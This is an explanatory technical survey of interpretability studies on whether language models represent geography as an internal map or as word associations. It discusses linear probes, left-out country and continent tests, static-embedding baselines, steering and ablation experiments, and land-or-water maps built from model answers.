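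Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, examined smaller changes of wording. They compared a neutral sentence about a word with sentences about, for example, its category or sensory properties. The direction in which each word's representation shifted typically differed from the average direction by about 38 to 50 degrees. Subtracting each prompt's mean before applying a transferred probe would therefore remove the shared part of the shift but leave some movement specific to each word. Hu and colleagues did not test place names or spatial probes.

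Meaningful conversation can have a larger effect. Lampinen and colleagues, whose "opposite day" experiment reversed a factuality direction, repeated the test with probes also trained on opposite-day prompts, so that a simple instruction would no longer make the probes fail. They then gave Gemma 3 27B scripted conversations, including one in which the model makes mystical claims about chakras.

By the end, the probes scored false answers to questions about the topic as more factual than true ones. On basic science questions, true answers still mostly scored higher. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the order of the scores reversed each time the speaker changed. Science fiction stories changed the scores much less, and the smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change.

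Lampinen and colleagues tested factuality and ethics, not spatial directions. A similar experiment could have a model maintain over several turns that Lisbon is in Norway, then apply a probe trained on place names alone to Lisbon and Madrid. If location behaved like factuality, Lisbon's predicted position would move north and Madrid's would stay roughly where it was.

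## Is it a map, or word associations that the probe turns into a map?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection to their own world map. A model might store only which country each place is in, not where the countries are. A linear probe could still produce a good map, because it is trained on true coordinates and can use each country's latitude as a weight.

### A map made of country labels

Suppose a model has one number each for Norway, Spain and Kenya, which is 1 if a place is in that country and 0 if it isn't. The activations for the three countries are equally far apart, so nothing in the model puts Spain between Norway and Kenya. A probe trained on two places from each country still learns to predict each country's average latitude.

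| Place | Stored as | True latitude | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromsø, Norway | (1, 0, 0) | 70 | 65 |
| Oslo, Norway | (1, 0, 0) | 60 | 65 |
| Bilbao, Spain | (0, 1, 0) | 43 | 40 |
| Seville, Spain | (0, 1, 0) | 37 | 40 |
| Lodwar, Kenya | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Malindi, Kenya | (0, 0, 1) | −3 | 0 |

The squared errors add up to 86 and the total variation is 4,386, so R² is 0.98, even though all the geography is in the probe's weights.

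This probe has two weaknesses that don't show up in its R². It predicts the same latitude for Oslo and Tromsø, although Oslo is farther south. It also can't locate cities in a country that wasn't in its training data. If the researcher leaves Spain out of the training data, the second number is always 0 in that data, so the ridge penalty keeps its weight at 0. The probe then predicts the training average, 32.5, for both Bilbao and Seville, as it would for cities in any other new country.

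### Leaving out a country

Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the missing country. They did the same with US states and New York boroughs. The table gives the average proximity error, where lower is better.

| Model | Country, included | Country, left out | State, included | State, left out | Borough, included | Borough, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
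| Llama-2-7B | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.331 | 0.473 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.068 | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.319 | 0.470 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.262 | 0.433 |

For the 70B model, the error for countries rises from 0.071 to 0.164, while random predictions would score 0.5. The probe places the left-out countries in the wrong position, but in roughly the right direction from the centre of the training data. It could not get the direction right if the model stored only separate country labels. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as "weak evidence" that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

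Comparing the result with 0.5 makes it look somewhat better than it is. If the model had only country labels, the probe would put a country missing from its training data at the average location in that data, rather than at a random point. If places were spread evenly over a disc, a probe would have an average error of about 0.29 if it always put the test place at the centre and located all the others correctly. Real places are clustered, so the figure for the world set would differ, and Gurnee and Tegmark don't report it.

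They also acknowledge that labels could explain the result if the labels formed a hierarchy. Suppose the model in the example has a fourth number, which is 1 for places in Europe. When Spain is left out of the training data, a ridge probe with a negligible penalty predicts a latitude of 43.3 for Spanish places instead of 32.5. The shared label moves the prediction north, towards Norway, although the model still contains no coordinates.

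Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model itself represents places using a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place a combination of the nearest points. A fine enough mesh would work as a map, so the difference between labels and a map may be one of degree.

### Maps from newspaper text

Word associations could supply such labels, since texts about Spanish and Portuguese towns share many words. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made this objection when Gurnee and Tegmark's paper appeared. He accepted their results but argued that a correlation between where cities are and what people write about them is "no substitute for a map". He also pointed out that much older methods had extracted geography from text.

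In one of these, *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph of articles from three US newspapers. They used a standard technique, latent semantic analysis, to compress the counts into 300 numbers per word, so that words used in similar contexts had similar numbers. They then compared the numbers for every pair of 50 large US cities and arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones were close together.

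No coordinates went into this map. Its correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Twenty-eight students who marked the cities on a sheet of paper scored 0.56 on the same measure, although they did much better than the newspaper maps on latitude and longitude separately.

Newspaper articles often begin with a city and its state, so shared state names could explain part of the result. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore also counted how often the city names occurred within five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlation was 0.32, but this count used about 250,000 times as much text.

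The method can't distinguish north from south, and a mirror image of the map would fit the word counts equally well. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) discusses this limitation and argues that a map-like representation doesn't strictly require spatial computation or a dedicated spatial memory. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2021) controlled how often words occurred together and found that standard word-vector models depend on these co-occurrences to reproduce maps.

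These studies separate the question of whether the probe supplies the geography from the question of whether the geography comes from word associations. In Louwerse and Zwaan's experiment, it came entirely from word associations, and no probe supplied it. We would expect this result if, as Karkada and colleagues propose, place names appear together less often the further apart the places are.

A more recent study comes close to removing the probe. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used a Google model that turns a whole text into a single vector. They chose two pairs of places at opposite extremes, added up the differences between the vectors in each pair and used the result as an axis. If d is this axis and c the vector for another place, its score is

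score = (c · d) / (‖c‖ ‖d‖)

This put about 81% of pairs of places in the right south-to-north order and about 90% in the right west-to-east order (Kendall coefficients of 0.615 and 0.795). An axis built from four places can't contain a separate latitude for every country, so the geography must largely come from the vectors.

But the map could still consist of word associations. A place scores high if its vector resembles those of the northern examples, for whatever reason. The Statue of Liberty, for example, ended up far from New York. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest this may be because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

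A city that appears in the sea on Gurnee and Tegmark's map may reflect an ambiguous name or a poor fit, rather than where the model itself locates the city. This weakens Marcus's most vivid example, which is that the map has North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic, where no competent person would believe they are. When a probe that minimises squared error can't distinguish two places, it predicts a point between them. The average of Birmingham, Alabama, and Birmingham, England, for example, is at about 43° N, 44° W, in the mid-Atlantic.

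Ernest Davis, whom Marcus consulted, proposed a better test. When the map puts a city in the wrong position, ask the model how far that city is from another and check whether the answer reflects the error. This would show whether the map affects the model's answers.

Davis also objected that the map treats longitude as a straight line whose ends never meet. The straight line comes from the target Gurnee and Tegmark chose for their probe, and probes with a globe as their target work too. Feuerstein and colleagues found that an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan ordered cities well across the date line. The text they used for each city included its country, though, so the ordering may partly reflect the country names.

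### Fixed word vectors on the same places

Gurnee and Tegmark considered the earlier work limited because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Barenholtz removed the difference in coverage by testing static word embeddings on Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset, with the same split and the same kind of probe. He represented each name by averaging its words' vectors, which are learned from word associations alone.

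An average of word vectors can't distinguish between two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which has one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, so Paris in Texas and Paris in France have different vectors. Each vector is trained to predict the words around links to its article and the other articles linked with it.

The table compares these vectors with two language models on the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector.

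| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 | 0.62 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

The entity vectors match Pythia on R², so a high R² for real places doesn't require a network that processes the name in context. But Pythia's median error is only half that of the entity vectors. Since R² depends on squared errors, Pythia must make more very large errors, which offset its greater precision on most places. Llama-2 beats the entity vectors on both measures, and its median error is less than a third of theirs.

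The entity vectors also have advantages over the language models, because they come with the identity of each place, which a language model has to infer from the name, and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. Barenholtz presents the vectors as proof that associations can be enough once the place is known, not as fair competitors to the language models.

To see what information a probe might use, he looked for words whose GloVe vectors were more similar to those of place names further east, west, north or south. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to American universities such as "purdue" and "ucla". Southern places were closer to words such as "mozambican" and "dengue". None of these words is a coordinate, but their similarity to place names correlated with the places' latitude or longitude, with correlations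 as high as 0.45.

Much of the information the Llama-2 probe uses overlaps with these static vectors. When Barenholtz removed the part of Llama's activations that static vectors could predict, the probe's R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference.

However, the higher scores must come from the layers that process Llama's input vectors, not just from having all the tokens of a name. Averaging the input vectors over all those tokens gave an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude.

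### Does the model order places within a country?

Barenholtz also calculated how well a probe would do if its only information about each place were the country. For every test place, he predicted the average position of the training places in the same country. This gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any real representation. A score of 0.9 on the world set is therefore no evidence that a model represents more about a place's location than its country.

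*There is a globe in your LLM* has the same problem. It kept only places whose country the model could name, so country labels alone might have produced much of the globe.

A map should also put places in the right order within a country. Barenholtz tested this by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlating what was left.

| Representation | Within-country correlation, latitude | Within-country correlation, longitude |
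|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Llama-2 does best, but these correlations are weak. Replacing each of its predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. This removes all ordering within countries but corrects places that the probe had put in the wrong country. Barenholtz concludes that language models' advantage comes mostly from identifying the right country.

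The low correlations may understate what the activations contain. Only about 4% of the variation in latitude is within countries, so fitting it would barely reduce the error of a probe trained on the whole world. The standard deviation within a country is about 20% of the whole set's standard deviation, while the Llama probe's typical error is about 35% of it.

Another of Barenholtz's experiments supports this. He removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, which brought the probe's R² down to 0.01 or less. A new probe trained on the remainder ordered places within countries much better than the first probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original activations already contained this information, but the first probe had mostly used the country.

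The static word vectors capture some of the order within countries, but much of it is missing from them, at least in a linear form. When Barenholtz also removed whatever these vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing random directions instead left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Richer word associations might contain the rest.

Gurnee and Tegmark's US dataset, which Barenholtz didn't analyse, supports the same conclusion. A probe trained only on US places located them much better than spelling alone could. The probe could still be using state labels, as it could use country labels in the world dataset, but the result shows that Llama-2 can represent location within a country in more detail than a correlation of 0.35 suggests.

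### Leaving out a continent

Neighbouring countries share vocabulary, so a probe might place Spain using what it learned from Portugal and France. Leaving a whole continent out of the probe's training data makes this harder. When Barenholtz did so, every representation did worse than always predicting the mean. For Llama-2, the pooled R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and for the entity vectors it was −0.03 and −0.68.

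The median errors for Llama-2 show where the predictions failed.

| Continent left out | Latitude error | Longitude error |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5° | 16.9° |
| Americas | 26.6° | 152.5° |
| Asia | 6.5° | 70.3° |
| Europe | 34.4° | 23.6° |
| Oceania | 54.4° | 147.8° |

With ordinary random splits, the errors are about 3° for latitude and 8° for longitude.

The huge longitude error for the Americas is poor evidence against a map, because even a perfect globe would fail this test. Suppose a model stores each place as a point on a globe, and the training places lie along the equator, evenly spread from 20° W eastwards to 180°. The best linear prediction of a place's longitude λ is then

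predicted longitude = 80° + 77° × sin(λ − 80°)

The linear probe works fairly well for its training places, but for a place at 90° W it gives 67° E, an error of 157°. It can't learn that longitude continues around the back of the globe if all its training places are on the front.

The latitude errors are more damaging. Asia and North America cover most of Europe's latitudes, so the probe didn't have to extrapolate, but it was still off by 34° for Europe. This counts against a single latitude axis that works the same way on every continent. Part of the error could be a constant shift for the whole continent, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's plots of left-out countries. A rank correlation for each left-out continent would help show whether it is, but Barenholtz reports only the errors.

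He concludes only that accurate probes don't distinguish maps from associations, not that language models lack internal maps. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and he notes that larger ones may generalise better to missing continents. Averaging word vectors also ignores word order, so it probably understates what associations can achieve. He recommends that researchers report results from static embeddings alongside any probe result, and say whether the model's advantage is finer sorting of the same kind or a different kind of structure.

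### A stable code can still be a list of associations

Static embeddings ignore context, so a probe trained on them would transfer perfectly between prompts even though they contain no map. Stability across prompts is therefore no evidence that a model has a map instead of word associations. Gurnee and Tegmark found that putting a question before the name makes little difference to the probe's R², which is compatible with either a map or associations.

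Putting random tokens before the name lowered the probe's R², which a static embedding couldn't explain, so the model must build its representation of the place in context. But that representation could still be a set of associations rather than a map, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

A better test would be to see whether the representation changes when it should. Barenholtz suggests using items whose described location differs from what their names and surrounding words imply. One could invent a town called Velmora and compare two sentences:

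- "A thousand kilometres south of Lisbon lies Velmora."
- "Lisbon lies a thousand kilometres south of Velmora."

Both sentences contain the same words, so averaging their static word vectors would give the same result. If the model works out the location, a latitude probe at the last token should put Velmora south of Lisbon in the first sentence and north of it in the second. If the two predictions were the same, the probe would probably be responding to the words and not to the place they describe. However, this would only test positions given in a prompt, and a model could pass without having a map of real cities.

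### Models trained on a known world

Researchers can control the associations by building the training data themselves. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* trains small transformers on geometric questions and answers about 5,075 real cities, each identified only by a random number. One example is `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`. The seven tasks cover distances, angles, compass directions, areas, perimeters, whether a city lies inside a shape and whether two lines cross. The models never receive coordinates, and the random numbers, unlike real names, give no clues about where a city is.

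Linear probes eventually recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from models trained on any single task except line crossing, which models couldn't learn when it was the only task. Training on distances produced thread-like representations, training on angles produced a flat sheet, and training on compass directions produced separate fragments. Models can therefore represent the same world in very different shapes, and a probe can still recover a map from each.

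When one model learned all seven tasks, a world map appeared in its leading principal components. No probe was used, so the map can't have come from one. Models that learned more tasks also had more similar representations, even when they had no tasks in common. Models trained on different pairs of tasks reached a similarity of about 0.85 in the later layers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The study also includes a version of the left-out region test. It adds 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and trains a probe only on real cities. When Atlantis was part of the model's original training, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others. Barenholtz looked for this generalisation in Llama-2 and didn't find it. Atlantis is an easier test, though, because it lies between continents the probe was trained on, whereas the Americas lie beyond one edge of the map.

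The results were less consistent when the model learned about Atlantis later, through fine-tuning. The probe's errors for Atlantis were nearly ten times as large when the new data included the distance task as when it didn't. Fine-tuning on distances alone let the model answer distance questions about the new cities but didn't help it with the other tasks. A model can therefore learn facts about a place without adding it to its existing map.

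*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* takes an existing language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and trains it further on sentences about 1,024 anonymous places scattered over a simulated city of 100 by 100 kilometres. Each sentence gives the distance and direction from one place to another, without coordinates. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model's answers for the other pairs were off by an average of 0.1% for distance and less than 1% for direction.

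Before this training, a nonlinear probe found no usable coordinates (R² of −0.01 and −0.10). Afterwards, R² was 1.00 for both coordinates, and the average error was 1.2 km on places left out of the probe's training. With only 40% of the pairs, the error was 2.1 km.

The researchers also compared the activations with the map, without using a probe. For any three places, they checked the distances and angles between the activations against the real ones. The correlations were consistently high. A model with only separate labels for the places could not have produced them, so the layout was in the model itself.

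Both studies show that transformers can build a map when it helps them predict their training data. They are weaker evidence about what a model learns from ordinary text. In the simulated city, the training sentences gave exact distances and directions between each place and about 800 others. People rarely write about real towns this way, and most pairs of towns never appear in the same sentence. The training also destroyed the model's general language ability, so the result may not hold for a model that has to do other things too.

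Even an accurate map of places didn't make the model reliable at navigating the roads between them. After the researchers trained it further on shortest routes, a probe could recover its position at each step with an R² of 0.99. But when they replaced one road in a route the model had previously got right, its next step was on a valid road only 12% of the time.

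## Do the model's answers depend on the spatial information a probe finds?

A probe can read latitude from a model's activations even if no later layer responds to the direction that encodes it. In that case, the model's answers won't depend on that direction.

Ablation and steering test whether they do. If h is the activation and v is a direction of length 1, then

ablation: h′ = h − (h · v)v, steering: h′ = h + αv

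Here h · v is the amount of v that h already contains, and α is the amount that steering adds. Many studies instead ablate single units by setting them to zero. If ablating latitude makes the answers worse, they may depend on it, but the edit may also have damaged something else. Steering can push an activation to values that never occur in normal use. Both methods therefore need a comparison with random units or random vectors of the same size.

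Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why a readable direction may have little effect. A model gives every word in its vocabulary a score and then converts the scores to probabilities. Let r be 1 for words that express a concept and 0 for all others, and let Jv be the change in each word's score after a small step along v. Then

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

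The standard deviations and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first standard deviation is small if later layers don't use the direction. The second is small if the prompt makes the concept very unlikely or almost certain. The correlation is negative if the step favours the wrong words.

Suppose a step north raises the score of "Norway" by 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. If "Norway" has probability q, the formula gives a change in that probability of q(1 − q), which is 25 percentage points if q is 50% but only 0.1 points if q is 0.1%. The same direction can therefore appear to have a large effect under one prompt and almost none under another.

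Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models. Steering had an 84% smaller effect when the first factor was low and a 95% smaller effect when the second was low. The output was mainly sensitive to a few dozen directions, which changed with the context and which ordinary probes often missed. Restricting probes to these directions improved steering by 17–118%, depending on the model, and lowered detection accuracy by only 3%. The best direction for detecting a concept may therefore not be the best one for changing the output.

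### Neurons that track location

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence that Llama-2 uses spatial information by searching its MLPs for individual neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as their probe. When they projected the activations of place names onto these weights, the result tracked the true locations of cities and other types of place. They argue that the model must use spatial features, because it learned these neurons without seeing the probe's coordinates.

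This is better evidence than the probe alone, since a neuron with such input weights responds to location. But the neuron's output might still not affect the answer. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore set one neuron at a time to zero in the 7B model, ran the model on Wikipedia articles and listed the ten contexts where predictions worsened most.

For one space neuron, all ten contexts were about climate. In seven of them the next token was a code from the Köppen climate classification, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna. The loss rose by between 1.76 and 2.11. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, the correct token's probability fell to between a sixth and an eighth of its former value. For another neuron, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten contexts and "Western" or "Southern" in two more.

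Climate depends on latitude, so the first list is what we would expect from a neuron that tracks location. But it would also fit a neuron that promotes the names of tropical climates, and the second neuron may simply promote the word "Europe". Any neuron has ten contexts where switching it off does the most damage, and Gurnee and Tegmark report neither the average damage nor the effect of switching off random neurons.

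*Language Models Represent Space and Time* reports a stronger test on a neuron that tracks dates. The test set the neuron's activation to a range of values while the model completed prompts ending in "was written in 19", and recorded the predicted decade. The top prediction changed for all three works tested (a song, a movie and a book). The paper also compares the neuron with nine random neurons from the same layer. A spatial version could set a space neuron to different values and ask the model which country a city is in.

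### Moving a city inside the model

*More than Correlation* attempted something close to this in 2023 with DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, which are very small by current standards, at 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained a probe to predict a city's coordinates, then changed the city's activation step by step to move the probe's prediction towards or away from the true location.

The first experiment used a separate classifier, trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Edits to a middle layer made the classifier more accurate when they moved the city towards its true location and less accurate when they moved it away. Random noise had no effect. Moving Tokyo's representation towards Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, but not by enough to change the predicted country.

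This shows only that the edit persists in the residual stream up to the last layer. The classifier could detect the change even if GPT-Neo never used it.

The second experiment used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt gave a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of". The researchers edited the representation of the place name's last token at layer 12 and let the later layers run as usual.

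| Result after 80 steps | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.18 percentage points | About −50 points, to nearly zero |
| Right country among the top five words | +0.35 points | About −70 points, to nearly zero |
| Average score of the right country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

The researchers suggest that edits towards the true location helped so little because the model was already near its best. The method itself may explain much of the imbalance between edits towards and away from that location. With a linear probe and squared error, each step multiplies the probe's error by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.95 for edits towards the true location and 1.05 for edits away from it, 80 steps reduce an error of 5° to less than 0.1° or increase it to about 250°. The edit away from the location is far larger, and an edit that large could ruin the prediction whatever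 its direction. The researchers report no random edits of the same size for this experiment.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) objects to measuring GPT-Neo's success against the true answers to geographical questions, because the model learned only to continue text. For a city in the US, for example, the natural next word after "the country of" is "the", but the researchers counted only "United" as correct.

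Even a clean result would not show whether the model uses coordinates or a country label. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting models, tests whether a method can change a city's country, continent or language separately. An edit to the country should change the answer about the country but not the answer about the continent. *MIB* generally finds that the three can be separated. If a model worked out country and continent from a single position, moving a French city to Japan would change both. Questions about distance or direction, which are hard to answer from a country label alone, would better test whether the model uses coordinates.

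### Does steering move the mug or promote a word?

Tehenan and colleagues steered the relations between objects. They took directions for relations such as "above" and "left" from their three principal components. They then asked the model where the object was and added one of these directions to the activation at the last token before it answered. They counted an answer as a success if it contained the intended relation.

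| Intended relation | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |
| All six | 446 of 600 (74.3%) |

They conclude that the model uses the spatial representation when it generates text. They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but that doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did by far the worst. The directions for "in front" and "behind" were nearly perpendicular in the full activation space and became opposites only after projection, so the projection may have removed much of what identifies "behind". But "above" and "below" weren't close to opposite in the full space either, and steering toward both worked every time.

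The bigger problem is that the vector is applied at the last token, where the model is about to name a relation. A vector that simply raises the score of the word "above" would also succeed there 100 times out of 100. Tehenan and colleagues made the vectors from sentences that contained these relation words. They don't report how often random vectors produced the same answers, or how often the model gave those answers without steering.

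*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* suggests that the layer at which activations are edited matters too. The 2026 study edited activations while models did arithmetic with months, weekdays and clock times. Changing the concept in the question had more effect in earlier layers, while changing the answer had more effect in later ones. A vector added at a late layer is therefore more likely to change the word the model outputs than its representation of the scene.

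Reversing the question could show whether the vector for "above" changes the mug's position in the model's representation or only promotes the word "above". When asked where the table is relative to the mug, the model should answer "below" if the vector changes the position, but would still answer "above" if it only promotes the word. Another good test would be to add the vector at the word "mug", many tokens before the answer.

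### The same edit under different prompts

In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) edited activations in ten models that take both pictures and text. Each question asked which quarter of a picture an object was in and offered four lettered options. The researchers averaged the activations at the object's name for each quarter, then added five times the difference between two of these averages to the activations at that name. They measured how much more often this produced the intended letter than adding a random vector of the same length did.

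When the prompt asked for only a letter, the edit worked in all ten models. The largest effect was 32.5 percentage points, in Janus-Pro-7B. Vectors for the wrong axis had effects of at most about 3 points. Edits in the first layers had almost no effect in any model, although the directions came from a method that finds the spatial code in early layers.

The effect depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It was at most 0.6 points in eight of the ten models after "Let's think step by step". It was positive in all ten after an instruction to describe where the object appears, which also leads to a longer answer.

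The code seems to persist while its influence comes and goes, partly because of when Wang and Xu measured the scores for the four letters. They did so immediately after the prompt, when a model that is about to reason wouldn't start with a letter. In three models, they also measured the scores once the reasoning had reached the answer. At that point, editing the object's name again raised the intended letter's score.

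An effect on the next token also doesn't guarantee an effect on the full answer. In Janus, the edit shifted the chosen letter by 40.3 points when the instruction was to describe the object's location, but steering didn't change the accuracy of the model's written answers. In non-spatial work, Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along a direction that normally favours "yes" can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

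### Silencing the units that work in every format

Martorell tested whether a model needs the part of its spatial code that all formats share. In Llama-3.1-8B, he zeroed the 286 units that predicted correct moves in all six descriptions of the grid. He then did the same with the units that tracked the agent's position in all six. He ran these tests only with JSON coordinates.

| Units silenced | Trials | Success rate |
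|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 59% |
| 286 units for correct moves | 100 | 55% |
| Units for the agent's position | 50 | 62% |

With so few trials, the results rule out a very large loss but not a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point drop runs from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of about 10. For the position units, it runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 20.

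If Martorell is right that units specific to one format are enough for the task, the model may not rely on the part of its spatial representation that persists across formats. A probe that transfers perfectly across formats could then be detecting information the model hardly uses to choose its moves, while the information it does use is encoded in a form that changes with the prompt.

The effect may also be small because the experiment left a shared code almost intact. A direction in the residual stream can be spread over all 4,096 numbers. Even if all 286 units were in layers 12 to 22, where most of them are, there would be an average of only 26 per layer. Setting 26 of 4,096 numbers to zero leaves more than 99% of an evenly spread direction intact (measured by squared length). Removing the whole direction with the ablation formula above would be a more thorough test.

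Martorell also tried to silence the format-specific code, but 59.7% of all units were correlated with correct moves under JSON. The model couldn't produce coherent actions when he silenced all of these units or only those in the middle layers. He notes that many of them probably just reflect the text of the prompt. So there is no direct evidence that the format-specific spatial code is necessary either.

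The model did best with JSON, but JSON may be the wrong format for testing whether the model uses shared units. It might rely on a more abstract code when given a drawn grid, though it did much worse on that format to begin with.

The result fits other cases where models represent information but use it poorly, such as the layouts in Lepori and colleagues' word walks. An and colleagues similarly conclude that models only weakly integrate spatial codes into their decisions, although the study's edits in the middle layers did shift the answers.

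### A world map drawn from answers

Another approach ignores the activations and reconstructs the map from what the model answers. Willison (2025), in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, describes an experiment by a blogger called henry, who gave models points from all over the globe and asked whether each one was land or water. If a and b are the logarithms of the probabilities of the two answers, the brightness of each point is

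P(land) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

For models that don't reveal their probabilities, henry asked each question four times and used the share of "Land" answers. Most of the maps had a point every 2°, which meant 16,200 questions per map.

The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 500 million parameters, answered "Land" everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, the map had smooth blobs roughly where the continents are, and the maps from the best of the larger models had recognisable coastlines. The blobs suggest that the smaller models weren't just recalling the coordinates of individual places, which would have shown towns as scattered dots.

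According to henry, the exact wording of the question didn't matter much, but there are no side-by-side maps or scores to support this. The test is also insensitive, since a point in the middle of the Sahara stays "Land" even if a new wording lowers the model's probability from 99% to 80%. Only points near a coast, or points the model is unsure about, would change.

The form of the numbers did have some effect. The map from one of the Qwen models contains a cross where latitude and longitude are the same number, as in 20° N, 20° E. No geographic feature follows that cross, so it must come from how the model processes the text of the question.

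To make these maps, henry gave the model coordinates and asked what was there, whereas most probes recover coordinates from a name. A model could do one task well and the other badly, or do both well using unrelated representations.

### Can an answer change while the map stays the same?

Other geographic answers are much less stable. Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Geography According to ChatGPT*, asked GPT-5.1 to name a country, 200 times with each of two wordings. The model answered Japan 168 times to "Name a country, please." and Canada 104 times to "Please name a country." They used a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model give its most likely answers more often than its raw probabilities would.

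A tiny internal change is enough to explain this. At temperature T, the odds of Japan over Canada are

P(Japan) / P(Canada) = e^((s₁ − s₂)/T)

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two words. Janowicz and colleagues saw no third country until they raised the temperature to 1, so the remaining answers were presumably the other of the two countries. The score gap s₁ − s₂ was then about 0.50 with the first wording and −0.02 with the second. At a temperature of 1, the same change would lower Japan's share (counting only these two countries) from about 62% to 49%. The low temperature turned a modest shift into a drop from 84% to 48%.

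The question also has no right answer, and answering it doesn't require information about Japan's location. The experiment shows that the model's choice of country is sensitive to syntax, but it isn't evidence that the model's representation of Japan's location changed.

Even for questions about location, the answer depends on more than the representation of the place. Suppose a model decides whether a city is in the north by computing

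score for "yes" = latitude signal + preference for "yes" under this prompt

If the latitude signal is 0.3 and the preference changes from −0.1 to −0.5, the answer changes from yes to no even though the latitude signal stays the same. Cities near the dividing line change first, so the errors could look geographical. The form of the question can have a similar effect, as with the mazes that models solved far more often when given a list of connections than when given a drawing.

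Mistakes can also arise when the model writes down its answer. The French towns placed on the wrong side of the Greenwich meridian were only missing a minus sign. An example output in *Coordinates from Context* (2025) gives the Champ de Mars in Paris a longitude of 48.855 and a latitude of 2.296. Both numbers are right, but the labels are swapped, so scoring the answer as a location gives an error of thousands of kilometres.

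Stable answers aren't proof of a stable representation either, since a model's later layers may be able to read more than one code.

Explaining why an answer changed would require measuring both the representation and its influence on the answer under each wording. A researcher could ask whether Lisbon is north of Madrid in two ways that produce different answers, and apply the same probe to the city names each time. If the predicted latitudes differ, the representation may have changed. If they don't, the researcher could add the same northward vector at "Lisbon" under both wordings to test whether one makes the answer less sensitive to latitude. None of the experiments on real places described here combines these measurements.
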